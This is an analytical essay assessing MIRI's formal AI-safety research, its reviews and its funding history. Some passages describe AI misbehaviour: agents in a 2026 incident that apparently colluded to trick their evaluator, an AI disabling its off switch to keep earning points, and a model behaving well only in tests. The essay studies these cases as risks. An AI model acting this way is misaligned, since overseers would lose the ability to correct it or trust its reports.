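For example, an environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. If the observations are then 2,048 times as probable under the 20-bit environment, it becomes twice as likely as the 10-bit one. The predictive part of this procedure is called Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

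Dewey's main reason for doubt in 2017 was that he could not find anyone who had used a complete description of this kind on a real AI system. Nobody seemed to have used one to predict, explain or fix a problem, or to design a system that avoided the problem. He allowed that this might be because too few people had tried. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI claimed. If the formal work was likely to apply to advanced AI, he expected some of its early results to apply to existing systems.

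He had three other reasons:

- Researchers found it extremely difficult to relate the best AI systems to complete descriptions. Those who tried had generally learned less than they did from other theory and from experiments.
- An ideal procedure might need so much computing power that engineers could only approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Dewey had not gathered evidence about this.
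- The theory might use the wrong concepts. Someone could perhaps describe a network that learns to predict as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and still not understand how it works or might fail.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple explanations and searching through possible moves. He thought Claude Shannon's work on information, Alan Turing's on computation and Thomas Bayes's on probability were better precedents. Machine learning researchers often use Bayesian reasoning to justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

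This standard is lower than Dewey's, because a theory can meet it by helping with one part of a system without describing the whole. Logical induction is the obvious candidate for such a theory, but it has not become an everyday tool of machine learning the way Bayesian methods have.

Much of Dewey's 25 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he gave this a 50 per cent chance, and thought the theory had a 40 per cent chance of applying if it happened and a 10 per cent chance if it didn't. His overall estimate would be 25 per cent. If he then learned that advanced AI would be a more powerful version of the machine learning of 2017, his estimate would fall to 10 per cent. AI has changed a great deal since then, but the leading systems are still neural networks, so Dewey's reasoning now supports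 an estimate below 25 per cent. The main way to avoid that conclusion is to expect a different kind of AI to replace them.

### Where the reasoning happens

Jessica Taylor, who coauthored the logical induction paper, explained MIRI's motivation by distinguishing an AI's top-level reasoning from its subsystem reasoning. Top-level reasoning follows algorithms that the designers understand. Those algorithms produce subsystem reasoning, and by default the designers do not understand how it works. The first two rows below are her examples, and the last applies the distinction to current AI.

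| System | Top-level reasoning | Subsystem reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Searching through possible moves and learning from games against itself | Whatever its network does to choose promising moves |
| A program that breeds strategies for video games | Keeping and combining the strategies that score well | Whatever those strategies do to predict the results of an action |
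| A language model working as an agent | The training procedure and the software that connects the model to its tools | Whatever the network does to plan and choose |

In Taylor's account, MIRI's main worry was that the first AI able to change the world's course decisively would be good at choosing actions for their consequences. Ordinary development would not produce this skill at the top level, so it would arise in a subsystem, probably with a goal that was effectively random and did not match what people want. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning that designers could put at the top level instead.

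Taylor also saw a reason this might be unnecessary. The best move in Go follows from the rules, but a program does not have time to work it out, so it faces a form of logical uncertainty. AlphaGo's search handles part of that problem without any formal theory. Later designers might handle more of it with the same kind of practical understanding.

Her expectation about where the skill would arise has held up well. The designers of a language model understand how they trained it much better than they understand the reasoning it learned. This is also a problem for MIRI, because the remedy is hard to apply to systems that have no top-level planner for designers to replace with a better one. The random goal is more doubtful, because companies train their models on human writing and human judgements. The resulting goals are unlikely to be random, although they could still be wrong in ways that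 matter.

### Is there a precise theory to find?

In 2018 Ngo called the view that rationality has a simple, precise theory "realism about rationality". He compared momentum in physics with fitness in biology. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and physicists can use it to make exact predictions about almost anything that moves. Fitness is a useful concept, but whether a particular animal is fit depends on many details of its body and surroundings. If intelligence is like momentum, mathematicians might discover its laws before anyone builds advanced AI. Ngo thought it was more likely to be like fitness, in which case a short theory will leave out most of what people need to know about a particular system.

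Demski replied that his view didn't depend on whether Ngo was right about rationality, since his aim was to become less confused. Shah doubted that people would learn much from this that mattered for the systems they were actually building. So they could agree that Ngo was right about rationality and still disagree about whether to fund the research.

In reply to Taylor, Soares thought instead that good reasoning about consequences has a short description, and that designers who knew it could build systems whose reasoning they could see. He found it plausible that every highly capable system must contain such a core, but his argument did not depend on this. He also did not think that people had to understand good reasoning to build capable AI, and said he would be less worried if they had to.

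Another commenter on Taylor's account expected subsystem reasoning to be a pile of hacks with no simple, complete description. If so, someone could know the ideal theory perfectly and still be unable to explain what a given network was doing. The success of language models is some evidence for this view, since their abilities come from a huge number of learned parameters. But those parameters may still contain a simple pattern that people have yet to find.

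Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, gave a reason to doubt that even a superintelligent AI would match an ideal theory. He saw no inherent reason for an advanced system to follow one coherent decision theory in every situation. It might choose very well in almost all of them and still have a stable flaw that an opponent could exploit.

One of his examples involves an agent that follows causal decision theory and an expert predictor. The agent can walk away or choose one of two boxes. The predictor has put a loss of $1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. If the agent thinks box A has a chance *p* of containing the loss, then A is worth 3 − 4*p* dollars on average and B is worth 4*p* − 1. These add up to $2, so at least one box always looks worth $1 or more. The agent therefore plays, loses $1 because the predictor guessed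 correctly, and will make the same mistake in the next round.

Few systems would meet such a predictor in training, so performing well in training would not reveal the flaw. If Casper is right, a theory of ideal choice will sometimes describe real AI badly. But testers could still use the puzzles that led to that theory to decide where to look for mistakes. This is a use for decision theory, though a much smaller one than designing a safe AI.

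### What a capable agent must know

Some recent theorems apply to agents regardless of how they were built. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents whose chance of achieving each of a wide range of goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, such an agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment without looking inside the agent.

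Choices can reveal a model. Suppose a robot can pull a lever 100 times and choose between two goals: that the lever works at most *r* times, or that it works more than *r* times. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches goals when *r* reaches about 70, it is acting as though the lever works about 70 per cent of the time.

The original theorem assumed that the agent does not choose at random and can observe its whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and showed that less capable agents also contain a world model. This matters for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and see only part of the situation they act in.

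These theorems are closer to Wentworth's hope of predicting arbitrary agents than to a plan for building one safe agent. They show that a precise theorem can apply to an agent whose workings nobody understands. But applying one to a real system requires showing that the system does well enough across a wide enough range of goals. The method also recovers what the agent expects to happen, not its goals, which are the main safety problem.

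A similar claim shows the risk of reading too much into a theorem. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what became known as the good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to *General agents contain world models*, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the disorder of its environment must act without randomness.

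### Copies that predict each other

Companies run many copies of the same model, which makes the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs less exotic than it was in 2013. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group of mostly Google researchers, develops a theory of such cases. An agent in this theory predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe. It can therefore notice that another agent is similar to it and treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Two identical agents of this kind can cooperate.

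The agents learn to expect similarity because, like AIXI, they give more weight to simpler worlds. Suppose two agents take 1,000 bits each to describe separately, but only 1,100 bits to describe together because they share most of their code. The pair would get a weight of about 2^(−2,000) if the agents were treated as unrelated, but describing them together raises it to about 2^(−1,100), which is 2^900 times as much.

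Each agent can predict accurately only if its list of possible worlds includes the true one, which contains the other agent. If the first agent adds the second agent's strategy to its list, its own best strategy may change. The second agent must then add that new strategy to its own list, which may change the second agent's best strategy, and so on. In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues devised the reflective oracle, a mathematical tool which gives consistent answers to questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Later researchers used it to let AIXI-like agents consider worlds containing one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on that work and offers an alternative to the oracle.

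This is good evidence that researchers outside MIRI have found some of its mathematics worth using. But they have used it to build more theory, which is still only loosely connected to real AI. A language model does resemble the paper's agents in one respect, since it can predict both its own actions and what it will observe. A network trained on records of agents predicting one another also gives an answer without getting stuck in an infinite regress of predictions. But companies normally take a trained predictor and reinforce whatever behaviour has worked, rather than using its predictions to plan.

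The paper's guarantees apply to agents that update their beliefs exactly on one unbroken history and plan ahead in particular ways. Developers instead train networks on batches of separate episodes, and no one yet knows whether this can reliably produce the same kind of prediction. The guarantees also do not cover models that improve their choices by writing out their reasoning.

The theory does suggest an experiment in which researchers give copies of a model different instructions and measure whether their choices match more than 75 per cent of the time. Above that level, cooperation has the higher expected payoff in Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game. Researchers would still have to decide whether the agent should reason this way, since the paper's agents follow a form of evidential decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein rejected.

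### Programs that read each other's code

Software can increasingly inspect other software before interacting with it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell argued that game theory was poorly equipped to analyze such interactions, since researchers could not always predict the result of a single game. They listed ten open problems. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved one of them for a particular proof system.

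The problem involves two programs in the prisoner's dilemma. DupocBot, a version of FairBot with a limited search, defects unless it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate. CupodBot does the opposite and cooperates unless it finds a short enough proof that the other will defect. The solution has three steps:

1. In this proof system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
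2. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the two must make opposite moves when they meet.
3. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will too, so it cannot cooperate while the other defects. Therefore DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues were partly responding to a security incident in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the reports they cite, the agents worked together to trick the program evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Such cooperation is dangerous, particularly if developers rely on one AI to report another's misbehaviour.

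Real agents rarely see each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information. They used eight programs, and those that earned more became more common. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was of a kind it would cooperate with. In one set of simulations, programs had to be 80 per cent confident and received clues about how their opponents behaved. When the clues removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 48 per cent every simulated population ended in full cooperation. When the programs needed only 50 per cent confidence, clues that removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty were enough.

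The sharp jump may be specific to these eight programs. It also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs when programs have a lot of information about each other, but there is no single point at which it begins. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before the theory applies to AI safety in realistic settings, above all because large neural networks are so different from short programs.

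One of their theorems applies more directly. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, reading each other's programs doesn't change the possible pure-strategy outcomes, and both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing has the same weakness, because an AI that can tell a test from real use can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Safety researchers already worry about this, so the theorem is mainly useful for identifying when the problem arises.

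Language models can avoid some of the difficulty by writing short programs to play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict from each strategy's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. Always giving the more common answer would score at least 50 per cent. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 88 per cent with the strategies' names removed and 84.2 per cent with every meaningful name in the code replaced. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices.

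Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round game, a copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The copies told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

Models much weaker than today's could therefore play the kind of game the theory describes. But they did so by reading and judging the code, without the formal proofs that make FairBot's cooperation secure. The other player also sees only the program that the model wrote. This setup suits cases where the program makes every decision, such as an automatic trading rule, but it reveals little about a model that can later decide to do something else.

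### Building successors

In the model that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied, an agent hands over control only if it can prove that its successor is safe. AI systems now help to write and test the software behind later ones, which sounds similar, but AI companies approve the new system using experiments and human judgement, and do not require a proof from the old one. The Löbian obstacle does not arise for a system that never tries to approve its successor by proof.

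There is still the more general problem of how anyone can justifiably trust a system whose decisions they cannot predict. The 2025 tiling theorem is hard to apply here because it assumes that each modification affects only one situation. Training usually adjusts numbers that affect a network's behaviour in a vast range of situations at once, so making it better at writing code could also change how it treats people.

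The tiling paper still interests people who think about systems that keep learning. In June 2026, a LessWrong post called *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* linked to the paper's 2013 announcement. The link doesn't show that the theorems have made any such system safer.

There is better evidence for Fallenstein's prediction that future AIs would take over the hard work of formal proof. Duclaux and colleagues used language models to formalize their results in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The project took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines of code, most of which AI agents wrote. The researchers did not have to trust those agents, because Lean checks every step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed a similar division between an untrusted suggester and a strict verifier.

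This makes it more plausible that an AI could prove useful things about ordinary software, including parts of its own. But the proofs in this project were about very short programs with exact rules. A trained successor has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody has written down its goals in a form that Lean could check.

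## How reviewers, funders and MIRI itself have judged the results

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work so hard to evaluate that in 2016 it organised a review of five papers and results from the previous 18 months that MIRI had picked as particularly noteworthy. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part, along with four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher at Google Brain. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it might make AI safer.

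Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff, rather than simply MIRI's best work, because it wanted to know what one more researcher would add and to avoid having Christiano judge work he had helped write. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, and the other concerned software that reasons about its own proofs. MIRI thought logical induction was the most impressive of the five, but it got the least outside scrutiny, since only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

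### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of the three finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). It asked the academics whether each paper was new, sound, significant and clear, and how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. It asked its advisers whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, how much it did to address it, and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

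The paper on self-referential proofs, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best. It uses HOL, a logic that proof-checking programs are built on. Fallenstein and Kumar placed a copy of HOL inside HOL and added an assumption, indexed by a number *n*, that certain very large infinite sets exist. If the inner copy can prove a statement using the assumption for *n*, the outer system can accept that statement as true using the assumption for *n* + 1. A program could therefore check a successor that checks a successor, and so on for *n* layers. This is the same pattern as the series of weaker and weaker theories in the work on tiling agents, but in working software.

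The academic who reviewed it called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet used the method on an actual self-updating program. The two advisers who read it disagreed about its value for safety. One rated it about as promising as other safety research, because its assumptions about future AI were somewhat less plausible than usual but the case for its relevance, given those assumptions, was much stronger. The other rated it less promising. This adviser expected AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and thought that if AI did reason by proof, it would probably arrive later and there would be easier ways around the obstacle.

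"Inductive Coherence" did worse. It describes a way to give mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them. One professor saw no reason to think the properties it guarantees are the ones that matter, and noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If it takes 2^(2^*n*) steps to reach stage *n*, a computer performing a billion steps per second reaches stage 5 in about four seconds but needs 585 years for stage 6. Anyone who has to decide early also can't tell how far the current probability is from the final one.

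Two advisers reviewed this paper, but only one review is public. That adviser thought the paper addressed a reasoner's power rather than its safety. A system that misses a pattern can be safe if it accounts for its uncertainty, and a system with the paper's guarantee can still be falsely certain of something until it has computed for longer. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common way to train AI by reward, estimates the value of each action and relies on the highest estimate. That estimate is often highest by luck, which makes the system overconfident. Double Q-learning corrects this by choosing the action with one set of estimates and scoring it with another.

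The third paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about learning from feedback that may arrive very late. One academic reviewer found gaps in the main proof and could not confirm the result, but suspected that the proof could be repaired. Jessica Taylor then posted clarifications. This is a small example of the kind of error Karnofsky worried about in security proofs, and of how review can catch it.

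Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar as a notable exception. After talking to its advisers, it compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other work it might fund. Some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable if someone did it well.

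The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. This scenario looks much more likely now than it did in 2016, because deep learning is behind all the leading systems and the 20 years run until 2036.

The two conclusions rest on different kinds of expertise. Computer scientists can judge whether a theorem is new and hard to prove. Whether it will matter for safety depends on what advanced AI will be like, and a professor of computer science may know little more about that than MIRI does. The advisers had thought about that question much more than the computer scientists had. Christiano had thought about it longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work.

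### What MIRI replied

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, but said that the two weaker papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explained that one paper gave a method of assigning probabilities that respects logical relations. For example, if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The other gave a method that respects observed patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of pi will think a distant digit equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. Soares did not find either method very interesting alone, but MIRI had learned that the simplest ways of doing the two things were incompatible, and logical induction came out of its attempts to combine them.

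If he was right, the reviewers were grading the wrong thing, because noticing the conflict was harder than proving either theorem. Bensinger had a different complaint, that Open Philanthropy had left out a paper MIRI submitted on the "grain of truth" problem, which applies reflective oracles to AIXI-like agents. He said it was the only submission MIRI had written with academic publication in mind. According to Soares, the paper did not meet the funder's other criteria. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a mostly Google group, has since built on this line of work, which supports Bensinger's complaint.

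Soares had told the funder beforehand that he saw only an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would call the paper on delayed feedback good, and a 20 per cent chance for "Inductive Coherence". His forecast was accurate, but it is weak evidence that the research was valuable. MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, and someone whose work was unimportant could have made the same forecast.

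In an online discussion with Bensinger and Soares, a critic called Gregory said he could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. Gregory thought that if MIRI could not persuade Dewey in 100 hours, it had poor prospects of persuading AI researchers in general. Soares blamed himself for much of the failure. He had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which disaster each research topic would prevent, when he should have said that MIRI did not choose its topics that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding halfway through, Soares discovered many misunderstandings.

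Soares also tried to identify where he and the advisers disagreed. He accepted that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI reasons. But compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to make AI safe without that understanding, and easier for basic research to change what kind of advanced AI came first. He agreed that work like double Q-learning was worth doing, but expected other people to do it anyway. None of these beliefs is about the quality of the papers, so better theorems might not have changed the advisers' minds.

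### Why the grants grew

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because it had doubts about the research. It thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Several of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the theorems:

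- MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right goals in detail as early as 2001, when few others were working on it, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved some money for this.
- A grant could bring more technical people into AI safety and make the field's ideas more varied.
- MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.
- The research might improve, particularly because some of the staff were starting to work on machine learning.

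It also thought its own assessment might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and if the work was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable because other funders were unlikely to support it.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It gave two main reasons for the increase. It had by then made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Before that, it had found nobody with comparable credentials who was nearly as excited about MIRI's technical work.

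One expert's enthusiasm is stronger evidence if the funder asked two experts than if it asked twenty. If each expert has a 5 per cent chance of being very impressed by work that is in fact unimportant, the chance that at least one of twenty will be impressed is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Open Philanthropy did not say how many it had asked. It remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder that maximises expected value can give millions of dollars on that basis and still expect the research to fail.

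Gregory had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. Gregory conceded after the increase, and Shulman sent the money to MIRI.

The third grant is less informative about the research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it was $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant and including money added in November 2019. The funder's view of the main arguments for and against had changed little. It set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee that advised it on effective altruism grants. In 2020 it gave another $7.7 million, bringing its four general support grants to about $14.6 million.

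These grants paid for the whole organisation, and from 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a different programme, so the rise doesn't show growing confidence in the mathematics. The review of logical induction is the only stated reason for a grant in this history that concerns the quality of a theorem.

### The shortage of advocates

In 2017 Dewey made a more general argument that if the formal work were very promising, more AI researchers would strongly advocate it, especially those who had thought carefully about safety. Good basic science usually gets some recognition even from people with different tastes, and work that applied to existing systems would interest the people who build them. The lack of advocates therefore made him think the work was less likely to be good basic science or to apply to existing systems.

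Dewey accepted that social reasons explained part of researchers' lack of interest, but doubted that they explained most of it. MIRI was outside the university system and wrote in an unfamiliar style. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole problem. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately and had praised the one by Fallenstein and Kumar, which prejudiced people would have been less likely to do. Other ideas from MIRI had also won over prominent researchers, despite the same style and reputation.

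He then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it thought so. But it had won fewer advocates among philosophers than he expected for such good work, and in that case he did blame social barriers and poor communication.

How much the lack of strong advocates counts against the formal work depends on how often good work by outsiders goes unrecognised. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 40 per cent credence that the work is valuable, and thinks worthless work has a 10 per cent chance of attracting strong advocates. If valuable work has a 50 per cent chance of attracting them, their absence should lower the credence to 27 per cent. But if valuable work by outsiders has only a 20 per cent chance, as the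 decision theory case suggests it might, the credence should fall only to 37 per cent.

Dewey thought an important difference between the two cases was that the few philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely were impressed, while the technical advisers who had studied the formal work closely mostly were not. He said the advisers' assessment was probably his most important evidence. His argument therefore depends more on the opinions of these few advisers than on the silence of the many researchers who had never looked at the work.

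### A survey in 2025

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed a broader sample in *Expert Survey*, asking researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one area. Respondents rated only areas they knew, scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). The second was that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

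O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with enough answers:

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Monitoring agents built on language models | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
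| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| Training AI on feedback from other AI | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |
| Mathematical analysis of how networks are optimised | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Decision theory and embedded agency, the closest matches to MIRI's research, both ranked in the bottom third. On average, though, raters leaned towards agreeing that solving these problems would significantly reduce the risk. Both also scored higher than some very practical work, such as training AI on feedback from other AI.

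The exact ranks mean little because they rest on so few ratings. Ten people rated decision theory and eleven rated embedded agency, while the top area had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, the score for decision theory has a standard error of about 1.5. Any score within one standard error of it would have ranked between 43rd and 61st, still far from the top.

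The second statement also puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged. Few people would expect $10 million to produce a theory of logical counterfactuals in two years. But decision theory would not have done well on importance alone either, since every area in the top fifteen averaged at least 4. The respondents were rating broad fields and may not have had MIRI's papers in mind, so the survey is better evidence about where experts would put the next $10 million than about the quality of the existing theorems.

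### MIRI's own verdict

In 2016 Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built a record of solving or failing to solve problems. In the decade since, logical induction has solved one problem from the 2014 agenda and the 2025 tiling theorems have made progress on another, but logical counterfactuals remain unsolved. That is a respectable record for a few mathematicians, but it is far from a theory that could guide AI design.

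MIRI moved its main effort away from the mathematics in 2017, the same year that Open Philanthropy became more hopeful about it. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the newer programme, so their verdict is weak evidence about the theorems. The 2024 strategy update expressed a broader pessimism that covered technical work by any method.

MIRI's pessimism about its own speciality deserves some weight, since organisations have every incentive to be optimistic about their own work. But MIRI was at least as pessimistic about other people's technical work, so its verdict doesn't show that machine learning research would have been a better choice for donors. The verdict does count against one belief behind Soares's 2016 replies, that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI came first. The leading AI companies went on training neural networks, and MIRI now wants governments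 to stop them from going further.

### Ideas that spread

Defenders can point to several ideas from MIRI that safety researchers now use widely. The most important is probably the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what people want. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, made it a central theme of his work, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI substantial credit for publicising and sharpening it. But MIRI had been writing about the problem since 2001 and made technical research its main work only in 2013, so the idea cannot have depended on the later mathematics.

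Corrigibility is a harder case. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an AI expects to earn 100 points if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will. It can gain 10 points on average by disabling the switch. Stuart Armstrong suggested a remedy called utility indifference, which compensates the AI for being switched off. If it gets 100 points either way, it gains nothing by disabling the switch, but it also loses nothing if the switch breaks. If it would lose even one point by maintaining the switch, it will let the switch break.

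Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found that Armstrong's original proposal did not work. Yudkowsky still counted it as progress, because people who knew about it could see that there was an open problem and would not casually assume that an off switch was enough. In his comments before the 2016 review, which Soares published, he said that much of the benefit to the world came from getting more people to this point, which did not depend on complex mathematics.

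Some formal thinking clearly helped here, since the flaw is easy to miss until someone writes down the points. But it took only simple arithmetic about an agent that maximises a score, not Löb's theorem or logical induction. MIRI's agenda also kept corrigibility separate from highly reliable agent designs. Dewey noticed that researchers at Russell's centre in Berkeley had taken up corrigibility and the problem of specifying values but were much less interested in the formal work. He took this as evidence against the formal work, because the spread of the other ideas suggested that researchers were willing to listen to MIRI.

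Learned optimisation is the idea most closely connected to the mathematics. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, argued that training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one its developers rewarded. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Taylor had described much the same danger in explaining why MIRI worried about goals arising in an AI's subsystems. MIRI's theorists had also studied a related problem in ideal predictors, which consider so many possible worlds that some contain intelligent agents with their own aims.

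So the formal work may well have helped people notice the danger. But Hubinger and his co-authors made their case almost entirely in words, and readers can follow it without knowing any of the theorems. If this is typical, the research has been most useful for training people to see problems. A donor who values it for that reason should ask whether the same people would have learned as much by studying real systems.

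## Timing, replaceability and the risk of speeding up AI

A theorem adds nothing to safety if someone else would have proved it in time, and it does harm if it helps careless people build powerful AI sooner. MIRI began its technical programme expecting that the work would take a long time and that nobody else would do it. Several critics thought that later researchers, who would know more about advanced AI and might have AI to help them, could do it better.

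### Work that has to happen in order

In the thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky called the research "highly serial", meaning that each step depends on the one before. The tiling paper, for example, has to work through the Löbian obstacle in logic before it can state the harder problems of agents that use probabilities or have limited computing power. Hiring more people does little to speed up this kind of research.

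Suppose two projects each need 100 years of one person's work. In the first, 20 years of the work must be done in sequence, and researchers can divide the other 80 among themselves. In the second, only 2 years must be done in sequence. With *n* researchers, the first project takes 20 + 80/*n* years and the second takes 2 + 98/*n*.

| Researchers | Time with a 20-year chain | Time with a 2-year chain |
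|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 4 | 40 years | 26.5 years |
| 16 | 25 years | 8.1 years |
| 100 | 20.8 years | 3 years |

If advanced AI is 15 years away, no number of researchers can finish the first project in time. A donor who waits cannot make up for the lost years by giving ten times as much later.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky concluded that slower growth might be good news for Friendly AI. He thought growth would speed up work on dangerous AI more than work on a theory of stable self-improvement, because the builders of dangerous AI could put together many separate pieces and would gain more from cheap computing power. In the example, growth that doubles both teams from 16 to 32 shortens the project resembling the theory by 10 per cent and the one resembling dangerous AI by 38 per cent. He wished he had until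 2055 instead of 2035. But he did not recommend trying to slow the economy, since anyone's effect would be tiny and many of the methods would be risky. One commenter objected that economic growth is a poor measure of the speed of research, because a cold war between the United States and China could slow their economies while speeding up military technology.

Muehlhauser had a related worry about waiting for others to act. In MIRI's post about effective altruism, he feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when developing the mathematics in time would be especially difficult.

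MIRI's present policy work follows from the same concern about time. One reader welcomed the change in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, writing, "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work." If governments stopped the most advanced AI development for decades, slow theoretical work would become more valuable again.

### Waiting to see what advanced AI looks like

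Sinick argued for waiting because researchers would make much faster progress once they knew what kind of AI they had to make safe. Karnofsky made a similar argument about the philosophical problems. In MIRI's transcript, he agreed that people would have to solve them, but thought the right way to work on them was to experiment with an actual AI. In the summary MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Yudkowsky answered that people might have neither the time nor the ability to make progress once such an AI existed, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build AI that was both extremely helpful with these problems and safe.

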